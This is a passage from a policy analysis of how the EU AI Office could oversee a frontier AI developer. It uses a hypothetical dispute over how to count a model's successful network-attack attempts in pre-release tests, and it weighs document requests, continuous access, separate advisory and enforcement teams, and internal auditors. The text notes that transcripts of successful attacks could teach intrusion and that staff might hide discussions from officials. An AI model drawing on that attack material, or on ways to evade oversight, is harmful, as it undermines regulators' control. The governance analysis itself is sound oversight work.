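With the full records, officials could settle the dispute about the crashes. Suppose the transcripts show that the model caused five of them and faulty equipment caused the other seven. Excluding only those seven leaves four successes in 43 attempts, or 9.3%. The head of safety would have been narrowly right, and the transcripts would help the developer. The Office might still conclude that 43 attempts were too few for such an important decision.

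But the transcripts of the four successful attempts could teach an attacker how to break into a network, and the forecast contains the training plan. Officials could study the transcripts in a secure environment and do without the plan, since they do not need it to count crashes.

Article 91 already allows such requests. They are easiest to justify when something specific prompts them, such as the line about the two testers, a report from an employee or a discrepancy between the Model Report and an independent test. Demanding the same records for every release would expose far more information and make the important memo hard to find among thousands of others.

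#### Continuous access

Only continuous access would reliably let the AI Office learn of the dispute before the release. An official following the tests could have asked on the day of the first crash whether the attempt would count. Continuous access also best fits Kwon and Casper's concern about internal models.

Letting the AI Office see everything the developer sees would expose half-formed ideas and the training plan, and would give staff the most reason to hold discussions where officials couldn't see them. The AI Office would also need officials who could follow several companies at once. If they watched the tests and raised no objection, the developer could later argue that the Commission had seen the problem and accepted it.

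For an ordinary release, continuous access probably fails the necessity test, because the Office can request nearly the same documents later. The case for continuous access is stronger for a very dangerous model that only employees use. Even then, a live feed of security alarms would serve much of the same purpose without including employees' messages to one another. Gomez and colleagues list continuous auditing by the company's own auditors as an option, which would be less intrusive still. A permanent feed to the Commission would probably need new legislation.

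### Separating those who advise from those who punish

Much of the fear about candour arises because the same organisation would read the memo and prepare the fine. The Commission could divide this work between two teams. One would read decision files and discuss them with the developer's staff, while the other would handle infringement cases and receive only evidence of serious problems. An independent official like the one BSA proposed could decide what information passes from one team to the other.

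Bank supervisors in the euro area both read minutes and impose fines, so strictly separating the two roles is not essential. Separation would also be awkward in a unit of 36 people, where the person who best understands a model may be needed on both teams. CCIA Europe opposed evaluators from the scientific panel partly because of a related conflict, since panel members can warn the AI Office about a model and then test it.

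The adviser could also work inside the company. An internal auditor reports to the board, is meant to see everything and cannot fine anyone. The Code already requires signatories to make someone responsible for assuring the board that the company manages systemic risk adequately. Gomez and colleagues compare audits of models with audits of how a company makes decisions. Model audits give the most direct evidence of dangerous abilities, but audits of decision-making cost less, cause less disruption and stay valid for longer.

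In the hypothetical case, an auditor could find out that the testers' memo never reached the chief executive without reading any attack transcripts. The AI Office could then read the auditor's conclusion. But the auditor would depend on the company for a salary. Gomez and colleagues also found little evidence that outside assurance of AI developers yet covers their decision-making as a whole.

Another approach would be to limit how the Commission may use a frank memo. A rule like the one in aviation could let the AI Office use the testers' memo to demand a new test but not quote it to prove negligence. The test logs would still be available as evidence, so the company could not gain immunity by adding admissions to its documents. The Commission could promise some leniency in its own guidelines, but a firm guarantee would probably require a change in the law.

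No such promise could cover everything. If an adviser learned that the company had deliberately hidden the 10.5% figure, the adviser would have to tell the people responsible for enforcement. Staff would therefore still be writing for a reader who might use their words against the company, but only if it had concealed something or acted recklessly.
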